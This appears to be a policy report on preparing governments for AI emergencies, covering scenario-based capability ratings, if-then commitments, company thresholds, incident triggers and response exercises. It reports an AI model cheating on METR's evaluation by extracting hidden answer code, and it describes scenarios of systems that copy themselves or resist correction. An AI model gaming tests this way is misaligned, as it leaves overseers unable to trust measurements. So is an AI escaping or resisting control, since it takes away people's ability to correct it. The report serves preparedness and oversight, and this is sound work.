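Three axes with two answers each give 8 combinations per class, or 32 across the four classes. The team looks for a scenario to fit each combination and takes the most severe if it finds several. The paper gives the library's size as 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

This procedure makes bias visible to others but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose the classes and axes. If the American planners had worked this way, they would have seen from the empty combinations that they were writing too many terrorism scenarios. The preference for severe cases skews the library. Every scenario fits at least two of the British government's five futures for 2030, but the scenarios fit Take-Off much better than Slow Burn.

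In this scheme, a capability pairs a function with a target. "Contain" is a function and "computing power" is a target, so "contain × computing power" means being able to cut off the computers a dangerous system runs on. Planners using this format have to specify both the action and its target, which a phrase like "respond to AI incidents" leaves out. The team lists 65 pairs and doesn't claim the list is complete.

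### Rating a capability

Raters take one capability and one scenario at a time and answer three yes/no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- *Applicable* (A): does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- *Deployable* (D): could a generally competent government improvise it in the time available?
- *Necessary* (N): would the response fail without it because nothing else could realistically take its place?

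They also give each capability two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) runs from a negligible effect to a major change in the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) covers the downsides of using the capability. A score of 1 means it takes only money and effort, and 3 means it causes harm that lasts for years after the measure ends or that falls on people who had little to fear from the crisis. They keep the scores separate because an average would hide the fact that a measure is both very effective and very damaging.

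Timing affects all of these ratings. A power to cut off computers is most useful before a dangerous system has spread, but at that stage people may not yet know they need it. Raters therefore divide the scenario into moments and look for the first one at which the need has arisen, a government acting in good faith knows about it and agrees to act, and the measure can reach its target.

To judge each capability on its own merits, raters also assume, by convention, that earlier capabilities that would help it are missing and that later ones that would act on its output are in place. A warning system, for example, gets credit for the damage that a good response to its warnings would prevent, whether or not the government could mount that response.

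### Turning ratings into priorities

To choose which capabilities to buy, a government needs a decision rule as well as the ratings. The rule is a test that a capability passes or fails in each scenario. A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes. Some rules also use a scenario's severity (S), which is 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

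| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if | What the government wants |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = yes, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2 | Help that doesn't backfire |
| Decisive-only | E = 3 and X ≤ 2 | Measures that change the outcome |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2 and X = 1 | Help that costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N = yes and E ≥ 2 | No gap that would ruin the response |
| Worst-case | N = yes, E ≥ 2 and S = 3 | Insurance against the most severe crises |

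The paper is not quite consistent about the last rule, since a note elsewhere gives the threshold as S ≥ 2. None of the rules include deployability, which separately indicates whether a government can wait for the crisis before acquiring the capability.

None of the rules weights scenarios by likelihood, because weights would bring back the forecasts the team wants to avoid. But an unweighted count isn't neutral, since a type of crisis that appears in more scenarios has more influence on the result.

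### An example with four scenarios

The following example is invented. A government is considering two capabilities. One is a lead body, an organisation that it puts in charge of AI crises before any occur. The other is a legal power to halt workloads in data centres. It tests them against four scenarios:

1. *Escaped model*: an AI system copies itself to rented computers in one data centre.
2. *Embedded system*: an AI system that resists correction is running throughout the country's data centres, alongside the software that hospitals and banks depend on.
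3. *Stolen model*: criminals run a stolen model on thousands of home computers.
4. *Grid attack*: an AI system abroad knocks out part of the electricity grid within minutes.

| Scenario | Lead body | Power to halt workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped model | E = 2, X = 1, necessary | E = 3, X = 2, necessary |
| Embedded system | E = 2, X = 1, not necessary | E = 3, X = 3, necessary |
| Stolen model | E = 2, X = 1, necessary | Does not apply |
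| Grid attack | E = 1, X = 1, not necessary | Does not apply |

The lead body is relevant in every scenario, but not equally useful. It is necessary for the escaped model because no existing department would take charge, and for the stolen model because police, banks and phone companies each see only part of the problem. When hospitals and banks are in trouble, existing emergency committees could do its job. It hardly helps with the grid attack, since the engineers already know how to restore electricity. The power to halt workloads doesn't extend to home computers or a system abroad. Using it would stop the embedded system but also shut down hospitals, which is why it scores 3 for externalities.

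| Rule | Lead body | Power to halt workloads |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Decisive-only | 0 | 1/4 |
| Do-no-harm | 3/4 | 0 |
| Load-bearing | 2/4 | 2/4 |

The ranking changes with the rule, even though the ratings stay the same. The no-regret rule counts moderate help, so the lead body scores well for being useful in many scenarios. The halting power gets no credit in the embedded-system scenario under this rule because of the harm to hospitals. The decisive-only rule counts nothing below E = 3, which the lead body never reaches, so the halting power ranks higher because of a single scenario. The load-bearing rule ignores externalities and counts a capability only where nothing else could do the job. The halting power then gets credit for the embedded system as well, and the two capabilities tie. If the embedded system were the only threat to humanity's existence, the worst-case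 rule would give the halting power 1/4 and the lead body nothing.

A score of 3/4 means that the lead body passes in three of the four scenarios, not that it has a 75% chance of being useful. The scores depend heavily on which scenarios are in the library. If the government added three more scenarios like the first, the halting power's no-regret score would rise from 1/4 to 4/7. A single rating can matter as much. If a rater decided that hospitals had good enough backups to lower the externalities from 3 to 2, the halting power would pass in two scenarios instead of one under both the no-regret and decisive-only rules.

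A ranking can also obscure how capabilities depend on each other. The escaped-model scenario requires both the lead body and the halting power. A government that set up only the lead body, because it tops the no-regret ranking, would have an organisation in charge but no means of stopping the system. It would be fully prepared for only the stolen model and the grid attack. With only the halting power, it would be prepared for the embedded system and the grid attack. It needs both capabilities to be ready for all four scenarios. Planners should therefore count the scenarios that a package of capabilities fully covers, as well as scoring each capability separately.

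### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tested the method on only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and they treat the results as an illustration. Members of the research team rated each of the 13 at most twice, so the test doesn't show whether outside experts would agree with the team's ratings.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, both forms of coordination, ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which containing a deployed system ranked first, passing in 32% of the 28 scenarios (about nine), while mobilising institutions passed in 4% (about one). This is much the same reversal as in the invented example.

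If the pattern is confirmed by a proper test, a government could start on coordination without first agreeing on its attitude to risk. The team recommends naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, without specifying which, and checking the government's working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators. Both steps cost little. Davis's joint headquarters did well for a similar reason.

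However, the rating convention may explain part of coordination's lead. A coordinating body works by passing decisions to others, and raters assume those others have the powers they need. In the invented example, the lead body's score for the escaped model rests on the assumption that somebody can halt the workload. A coordinating body might rate much lower in a government that has few of the other capabilities, and most governments are in that position with AI.

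The findings on loss of control are more worrying, because some scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. The team concludes that a government with only some of the capabilities may in effect have none. Even the complete set could easily fail. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working when needed, all 12 would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Raising that to about 89% would require each to work 99% of the time. A planner could reduce the number of indispensable capabilities by creating substitutes, such as a second legal route to halting a workload.

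The figure of 12 is uncertain. It could be too low because 52 capabilities have no ratings yet, or too high because a small team may miss substitutes that an experienced emergency planner would see at once. The raters judged few capabilities indispensable in the biological scenarios, perhaps because of decades of public health planning, or perhaps only because they are more familiar with how such responses work.

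The team judged that a competent government could not improvise most of the 13 capabilities in time. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was larger for loss of control (62%) and power concentration (57%) than for biological threats (38%) and cyber threats (36%). Governments already have laboratories, quarantine laws and cyber security agencies, but they have nothing comparable for dealing with a system that resists being switched off.

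A fuller test would not cost much. Rating 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios means 1,820 assessments. If three raters each spent ten minutes on every assessment, the work would take 910 hours, or about six working days for each member of a panel of 20. Raters may need longer, since they have to write down their reasons before they score. But even at an hour each, the exercise would cost far less than most of the capabilities on the list. Finding enough people who understand both AI and emergency law would probably be harder than paying them.

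The method also measures only which capabilities a crisis would require, not which ones a particular government already has. The usefulness of a capability varies by country. The power to cut off computing, for instance, is more useful to a country that hosts the computers.

### Changes that have no crisis moment

The four classes leave out gradual disempowerment. Where they could, Mengesha and colleagues chose threats with clear trigger events, because these make it easier to tell when a crisis begins and where a government could intervene. One power-concentration scenario in their library, "Winning the AGI Race", shows the limits of this approach. It had no indispensable capability and none that the raters considered decisive. The team suggests that its list of capabilities may have a gap, or that the scenario may not be suited to an emergency response.

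The rating procedure can break down when change is slow. In the benefits system described earlier, the share of decisions that no official can check rises from 10% to 50% over ten years, or four percentage points a year. To rate the government's ability to return to human decision-making, raters have to find a moment when the need exists, the government agrees to act, and the measure can still work. Ministers might not accept that there is a problem until the share passes 40%, midway through the eighth year. But by the sixth year, too many of the officials who know how to decide a case by hand might have left. No moment would then meet all three conditions, so raters would mark the capability "not applicable" and give it no score. The results wouldn't show planners that the country had lost its chance to act.

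The deployability gate misleads in the opposite direction. Raters must judge whether the government could improvise the capability within the scenario's timescale. They would probably say yes, since ten years is long enough to recruit and train almost anyone, and that answer implies that no advance preparation is needed. But the difficulty in a slow change is usually willingness rather than time, because the government has to spend money on human caseworkers while the machines seem to be doing the job well.

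None of this rules out the older methods. The Californian water agency used RDM to prepare for a drier climate over about 25 years, with no single day on which a crisis would begin. The scheme of avoidance, defence and remedy can also handle slow change, because its "initial harm" can be either an event or a condition that spreads, such as decisions made without effective oversight. Planners would have to replace the moment of response on which the crisis version depends.

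They could do so by rating a capability at several dates instead of one. For the benefits system, a programme to keep enough trained caseworkers might score E = 3 if it began in year two, 2 in year five and 1 in year eight. With externalities of 1, it would pass the no-regret rule at the first two dates and fail at the third, so the department would have to start before year eight. Raters could also drop the test of whether the government would agree to act and record its likely reluctance separately. The planner needs to know about a measure that would work in year two but that no minister would support until year eight, and the crisis version of the method would leave such a measure out.

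## Setting the conditions for action in advance

The benefits department has to start retaining caseworkers years before its ministers will see a problem. It can ask ministers in year one, while the question is still hypothetical, what share of uncheckable decisions should trigger the programme. If the work must begin by year five, when the share reaches 30%, and the department needs a year to get the money, ministers should set the trigger at 26%, which the share reaches in year four.

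That figure is a trigger for the programme. Agreeing on it early spares officials an argument about principles during a crisis. It also lets people who disagree about the future reach a deal, since a minister who thinks the share will never reach 26% gives up little by promising to act if it does.

A complete trigger has six parts:

1. an indicator, the thing to watch
2. a threshold, the value that counts as a crossing
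3. a measurer, who takes the reading
4. an action
5. an actor with the legal power to carry it out
6. a condition for standing down

It is easy to write the first two and leave the others for later, which means settling them during the emergency.

### Adaptive pathways

Water planners have long used triggers because they cannot say how fast the sea will rise. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined two earlier methods and tried the result on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners using the combined method take a few actions now and map out what they could switch to later.

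The map depends on *adaptation tipping points*, the conditions under which an action stops meeting the plan's objectives. Each action has a "sell-by date", which comes sooner in some scenarios than in others. In one illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can then switch to any of four actions, A to D. A and D work for the rest of the century in every scenario. B lasts only about five years before planners must switch again. C works in every scenario but one, so planners who choose it, perhaps because it is cheaper, have to watch for signs of that scenario.

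Signposts are the things to watch, and a trigger is the value of a signpost at which the next action starts. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish four responses that the benefits department could use. A *defensive* action protects the plan without changing it, for example by publishing audits to answer critics. A *corrective* action adjusts the plan, for example by capping the share of automated decisions. A *capitalizing* action takes advantage of good news, such as audits that show fewer errors than expected. If the assumptions behind the plan have failed, the department *reassesses* the whole plan.

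The method suits slow, measurable changes. For Haasnoot and colleagues, a rough date for a tipping point is enough, say between 40 and 60 years away. AI planners may have only months, and their instruments are much worse than the tide gauges used to track sea level.

### If-then commitments

AI companies adopted a narrower kind of trigger. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the general form: if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if the protections aren't ready.

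Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. If the model would give that person a substantial chance of success, perhaps above 10%, the developer may release it only in a form that prevents even a determined user from extracting the advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not even store the model.

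Nobody can test this capability directly, because the ideal experiment would have volunteers build and release a weapon. Researchers can instead use harmless laboratory tasks or, more cheaply, ask the model questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the capability, but one that passes may or may not have it. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, making the protections compulsory when tests show that the capability is near.

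He thought voluntary promises would not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and that regulation would have to follow. He also doubted that if-then commitments suit harms that build up through many small incidents, as much of gradual disempowerment would.

Anthropic had promised to pause deployment and development as needed to keep its safety commitments. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky had foreseen something similar and suggested that early commitments include an "escape clause" for when a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. There is a real argument for such a clause,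 because a pause by the most careful company could leave the least careful one in front. But a government should not count such a pause among its own protections, because the promise lapses under competition, when it is hardest to keep.

### Different thresholds for the same danger

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set the companies' wording side by side. In shortened form, it compares like this:

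| Company | Cyber attacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None: version 2.2 of its policy left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category | Progress at double the expected rate, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Progress substantially faster than historical rates |
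| OpenAI | *High*: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. *Critical*: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on harm and OpenAI's on ability, so a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing DeepMind's. Such differences had visible effects in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a practice network on which an attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 but crossed no cyber threshold, because Anthropic had not set one. Anthropic chose to hold Mythos Preview back, but it could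 have decided otherwise.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard, under which any complete attack on that network within a fixed computing budget would require stronger safeguards at every company. They justify it by estimating expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the chance of success and the damage from each success. For ransomware against large firms, they assume that a model like Mythos adds 5,000 attempts a year, that 60% succeed and that each success costs $4 million, for a total of $12 billion. Across all types of attack, they estimate that a publicly available model would cause about $68 billion of harm a year. They compare this with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from Californian and New York law.

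Most of those inputs are the team's own guesses, and the 60% comes from ten attempts on a practice network. The estimate also ignores how AI helps defenders. Even so, it would have to be about 68 times too high for public release to fall below the benchmark. Release to vetted customers is much closer to the benchmark, and the result depends on how well the vetting works, which nobody has measured. The team could not set a floor for biological weapons because no existing test is hard enough, widely accepted and able to cover every stage from planning to release.

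### Astra crosses the line

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied its highest cyber threshold for the first time. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from internal evaluations and expert assessments. By 18 August, it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios's "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the evidence on Astra and a separate incident in which the company's agents had attacked another firm as reasons for greater urgency about safeguards.

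OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It now believed that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find new weaknesses in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Two days later it released Astra but limited access to the most powerful cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

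The threshold did change OpenAI's behavior, at some commercial cost. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, and chose the response. It had also changed the consequences of a "critical" rating. Under the framework Karnofsky described in 2024, the company could release a model only if safeguards brought its risk score down to "medium", and had to stop developing one that remained "critical". In September 2026, OpenAI described the requirement as "stronger safeguards during development and before release", which gives outsiders less to check.

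A government watching from outside had 27 days between the first announcement and the release. That might be long enough to use a power it already held, but probably not to pass a law creating one.

### Triggers based on incidents

Capability tests are meant to detect a danger before it causes harm. Governments can also act on incidents, and *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines which ones should get an international response. It proposes eight criteria and applies them to ten cases, some of them real. Officials first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the case is in scope. They then escalate a few kinds of incident immediately, including the theft of model weights and a developer's loss of control. For the rest, they ask whether the incident fits a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, whether it is irreversible,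 and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness elsewhere.

Under the criteria, five of the ten cases called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no response. A case of an autonomous agent pursuing its own strategy called only for an alert. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyber attack.

Gomez and colleagues found that existing laws often apply too late. California's law counts the theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then the thieves may have copied the weights, and the developer may never learn what they did with the copies. The World Health Organization avoids this problem with smallpox by requiring countries to report even a single case.

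It is harder to set triggers for harms with no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that responded to any such harm would always be active, but ignoring them all would leave the problem undetected. Gomez and colleagues borrow a solution from banks, which expect some fraud and investigate when losses exceed a set level. The benefits department could do the same for gradual disempowerment. If the share of uncheckable decisions normally rises by four percentage points a year, a rise of eight would start an inquiry. The department should also keep its fixed trigger of 26%, because a steady rise of four points a year would never start an inquiry under this rule.

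### Thresholds for automated research

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, replied in August that the word could mean almost anything, and proposed turning it into an if-then commitment. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff out of that research. The company could use them instead to bring existing AI to more users, or for work that makes further automation safer, including work on society's defences. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

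The think tank's authors are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they want the government to prepare in ways it won't regret. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, give five criteria for any measure:

1. It targets only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
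3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. It does not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

The recommendations that follow are mostly for developing the means to act, such as incident reporting, ways to verify what a data centre is doing, and $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The proposal leaves the hardest part, setting the thresholds for action, for later.

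Anterola and colleagues propose a floor of progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months, measured on an index of many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude models rose from 145 to 161 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the floor.

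By contrast, the factor of 2.7 in the same figures exceeds Anthropic's own threshold, which is double the expected rate. The company could reply that the threshold applies only to progress over a full year, and only if automation plausibly caused the speed-up. Anthropic also chose the benchmarks in its index. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's measurements suggest a new, faster trend since Mythos, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August. A government that tied a trigger to the pace of progress would therefore have to decide whose index to use before it knew the results.

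The baseline for measuring risk also needs to be set in advance. Companies often judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which total risk rises undetected. If each model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, and everyone accepts each increase as small, the risk after ten models is about 2.6 times the original level (1.1¹⁰).

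### One trigger and three answers

The following trigger is a hypothetical example, and Britain would need a new law to adopt it. It uses the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person rather than how long the model runs.

| Part | Content |
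|---|---|
| Indicator | The model's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks |
| Threshold | 40 hours or more, about one working week |
| Measurer | The AI Security Institute, within 14 days of receiving the model |
| Action | No British data centre may use the model for AI research until the developer has monitoring that the institute has approved |
| Actor | The technology secretary, by a legal order |
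| Standing down | The order ends when the institute certifies the monitoring, or after 90 days unless the secretary renews it and publishes reasons |

The order lets ordinary customers use the model, in line with the second of the five criteria. It ends when safeguards improve, because a model's abilities, unlike a flood, don't recede.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with such attempts:

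| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Would the order follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a result of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. A result of 270 hours means it can do nearly seven weeks of skilled work. A minister could cite METR's standard method to avoid the order, or either of the others to impose it. Even the standard method leaves room for argument, because its interval ends at 40 hours. If the law used that upper end as a precaution, a threshold of "40 hours or more" would require an order, but "more than 40 hours" would not.

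METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this sensible judgement on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, not on the time horizon. A confidentiality agreement also required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. METR understood the review to cover only confidential material, and it cautions the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

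A better version of the trigger would specify beforehand how to score cheating. Counting it as failure is reasonable for estimating useful work, but it ignores the model's ability to get round restrictions, which matters a great deal to loss of control. The institute could report the rate of cheating as a second indicator with its own threshold. The law should also specify what happens when no test result is reliable. The secretary might impose the restriction for 30 days while the institute runs different tests, so that a developer gains nothing from a model that makes the results unreliable. This would sometimes delay a harmless model by a month.

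A 40-hour threshold may also be too high to measure reliably. METR's "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The institute should start building longer tasks now, because it could not enforce the trigger without them.

### Triggers set too late

Preparation takes time, so a plan needs a signal that comes before the trigger. Suppose the institute needs a year to recruit testers and learn to inspect monitoring systems. The Institute for Progress puts the doubling time of software horizons at roughly seven months. At that rate they grow 3.3-fold in a year, so preparation for a 40-hour trigger should begin when horizons reach about 12 hours (40 ÷ 3.3). Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) puts the doubling time at about four months. Horizons would then grow eightfold in a year, and preparation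 should begin at 5 hours. Sol's lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, is just short of the first signal and more than twice the second.

Setting every threshold very low would cause frequent false alarms, which cost money and may make officials hesitate at the next alarm. It helps to match the size of the action to the strength of the evidence. Officials can start hiring and testing on a doubtful signal, since both are useful anyway, but wait until the trigger is met before restricting a data centre.

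People can also let a threshold pass without admitting it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments that someone might have written in 2020. One condition is that AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour. The post argues that models have now met or nearly met every condition on its list, and concludes that companies should pause. Since nobody made those commitments, and it is easy to choose conditions after the event, the conclusion doesn't follow from the list alone. Planners can still learn from the post by publishing their triggers with a date and requiring a written reason for every later change, so that the public can see if a threshold moves each time a model approaches it.

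### Pressure from rivals

A company that stops at a threshold while its competitors carry on may lose customers, staff and investors without making anyone much safer. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its protections will be effective for society only if other developers provide similar ones. A common floor helps because every company has to act at the same point. For now, though, nobody enforces Anterola and colleagues' floor, and a legal duty in one country doesn't cover developers elsewhere. The plans to prohibit superintelligence or build it under an American-Chinese agreement would extend the triggers abroad, but each government would have to trust the other's measurements or take its own.

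An escape clause is probably unavoidable until then, and it needs the same six parts as any other trigger. "A significant lead" is an indicator without a threshold, and a company that judges its own lead has an incentive to find it too small. A government could write the British order so that it lapses if the institute finds that an unrestricted rival has a model at least as capable, using the same tests and scoring cheating the same way. The technology secretary would have to publish that finding. The developer could then resume its research, but monitoring would stay compulsory so that it could still notice when something goes wrong.

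## Preparing and rehearsing an emergency response

An AI emergency would require dozens of organisations to act within hours, whereas a trigger covers one step by one official. Many of the people involved would be meeting for the first time. A response plan sets out beforehand who does what, and an exercise tests whether they can do it.

### The stages of a response

The table shows one way Britain could divide the work. It is not official policy, and the power to stop a workload would need a new law.

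| Stage | Question | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something wrong? | The developer, the organisation under attack, or the AI Security Institute |
| Attribute | Who or what is behind it, and did they intend it? | The National Cyber Security Centre and the intelligence agencies, using the developer's records |
| Decide | What should the country do, and at what cost? | Ministers meeting in COBR, the government's crisis committee |
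| Contain | How can we stop it spreading? | Data centre and network operators, under a minister's order |
| Recover | Which services must return first? | Hospitals, banks and utilities, with the departments that oversee them |
| Inform the public | What should people know and do? | One named spokesperson, from the first day |

These stages overlap. Containment may have to begin before anyone knows who is responsible. Planning for recovery also affects the decision whether to shut down a network, since a minister who knows that hospitals can manage without it for three days will be more willing to do so than one who has to guess.

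Cyber planners already have a procedure for writing such a plan, described in *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* by Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues. The procedure starts with forming a team that includes a lead body and the main organisations that would respond. The team surveys the threats, sets objectives, works out courses of action, drafts the plan, and then looks for ways it could fail.

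A government can also extend the system it uses for other disasters. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) recommends this for China, which has had a single framework since the early 2000s. The framework, "One Plan, Three Systems", combines contingency plans with institutions, procedures and laws. A Chinese standards body, TC260, already recognises loss of control and AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction as threats. The drawback is that such systems were developed for disasters like floods and earthquakes, where local officials can see the damage, while the first sign of an AI emergency may be an entry in a company's logs.

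An AI emergency may also look like an ordinary failure, so an engineer dealing with a power cut would need to know when to suspect AI and whom to call. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined the UK's readiness for AI security incidents. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the think tank's warning that the risk of major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure, keeps growing as AI spreads.

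### What Washington lacked in 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three emergencies: an AI system that escapes control, a foreign power that steals a powerful model, and users who get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

In the first, a company's AI speeds up its research tenfold. The safety team asks for a pause, but executives refuse because a less careful rival might catch up. Some employees would be willing to warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

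Wasil and colleagues proposed several ways for the US government to learn of an AI emergency sooner. Officials would interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly. Inspectors would work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants, and staff who could recognise an AI emergency would answer a hotline. At the time, government testers saw only what companies chose to show them. An executive order required developers to share safety test results but not to run tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government's National Preparedness Report left out AI risks.

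Wasil and colleagues propose that the government use the first 48 hours to halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights, and bring together experts on AI and national security. These steps are sensible, but officials could not halt a private company's project in two days unless they already knew which law allowed it. The team concentrated on preventing model theft because a fast response to it achieves little. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) likewise urges governments to protect weights and algorithmic techniques.

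In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was still calling for greater awareness among policymakers and a faster response (CNAS, 2025). Its reason was that nobody knows what form the emergency will take, which Wasil and colleagues had also given as a reason to prepare early.

### How a "Day After AGI" exercise works

RAND developed its "Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later version in which security officials and telecommunications companies worked through an information warfare crisis. The Day After AGI series applies the format to AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains that the US will probably make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to legislate for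 in advance.

Ten to 16 people play for two hours without preparation. They usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

In the first turn of a Day After game, an expert briefs the players on incomplete intelligence. The players question the expert, discuss their objectives and options, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they have to decide again. They then review their first decision, and some groups also work backwards to what could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record the judgements the discussion depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or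 "playbooks", that somebody should have written. The Canadian workshop Cass-Beggs and da Mota reported on took a full day and compared several futures, whereas a Day After game puts players through one.

### An attack that nobody could attribute

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems for water and power across the US, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading worldwide, have begun taking over factories, and do not communicate with anyone.

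The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted China to join an international coalition. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The US could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so players in every run asked for faster ways to attribute an attack.

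They also found measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as defending critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures are valuable because the threat can grow while ministers wait for attribution. If the agents doubled the number of machines they controlled every day, they would control 128 times as many by the second meeting, seven days later. A response plan should list the steps that ministers can take before they know who is responsible.

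Players found it difficult to shut systems down. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off selectively. Private companies own most of the equipment, and many of the robots may come from abroad. The players fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, but officials can't tell from it what to unplug first. One group realised that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that the government would use to coordinate its response.

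Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted a kind of civil defence, in which people might destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for recovery. Neither group reached agreement. A government should decide this beforehand, because it would struggle to stop people once it had told them to destroy machines.

### What the other games added

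RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games played between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure.

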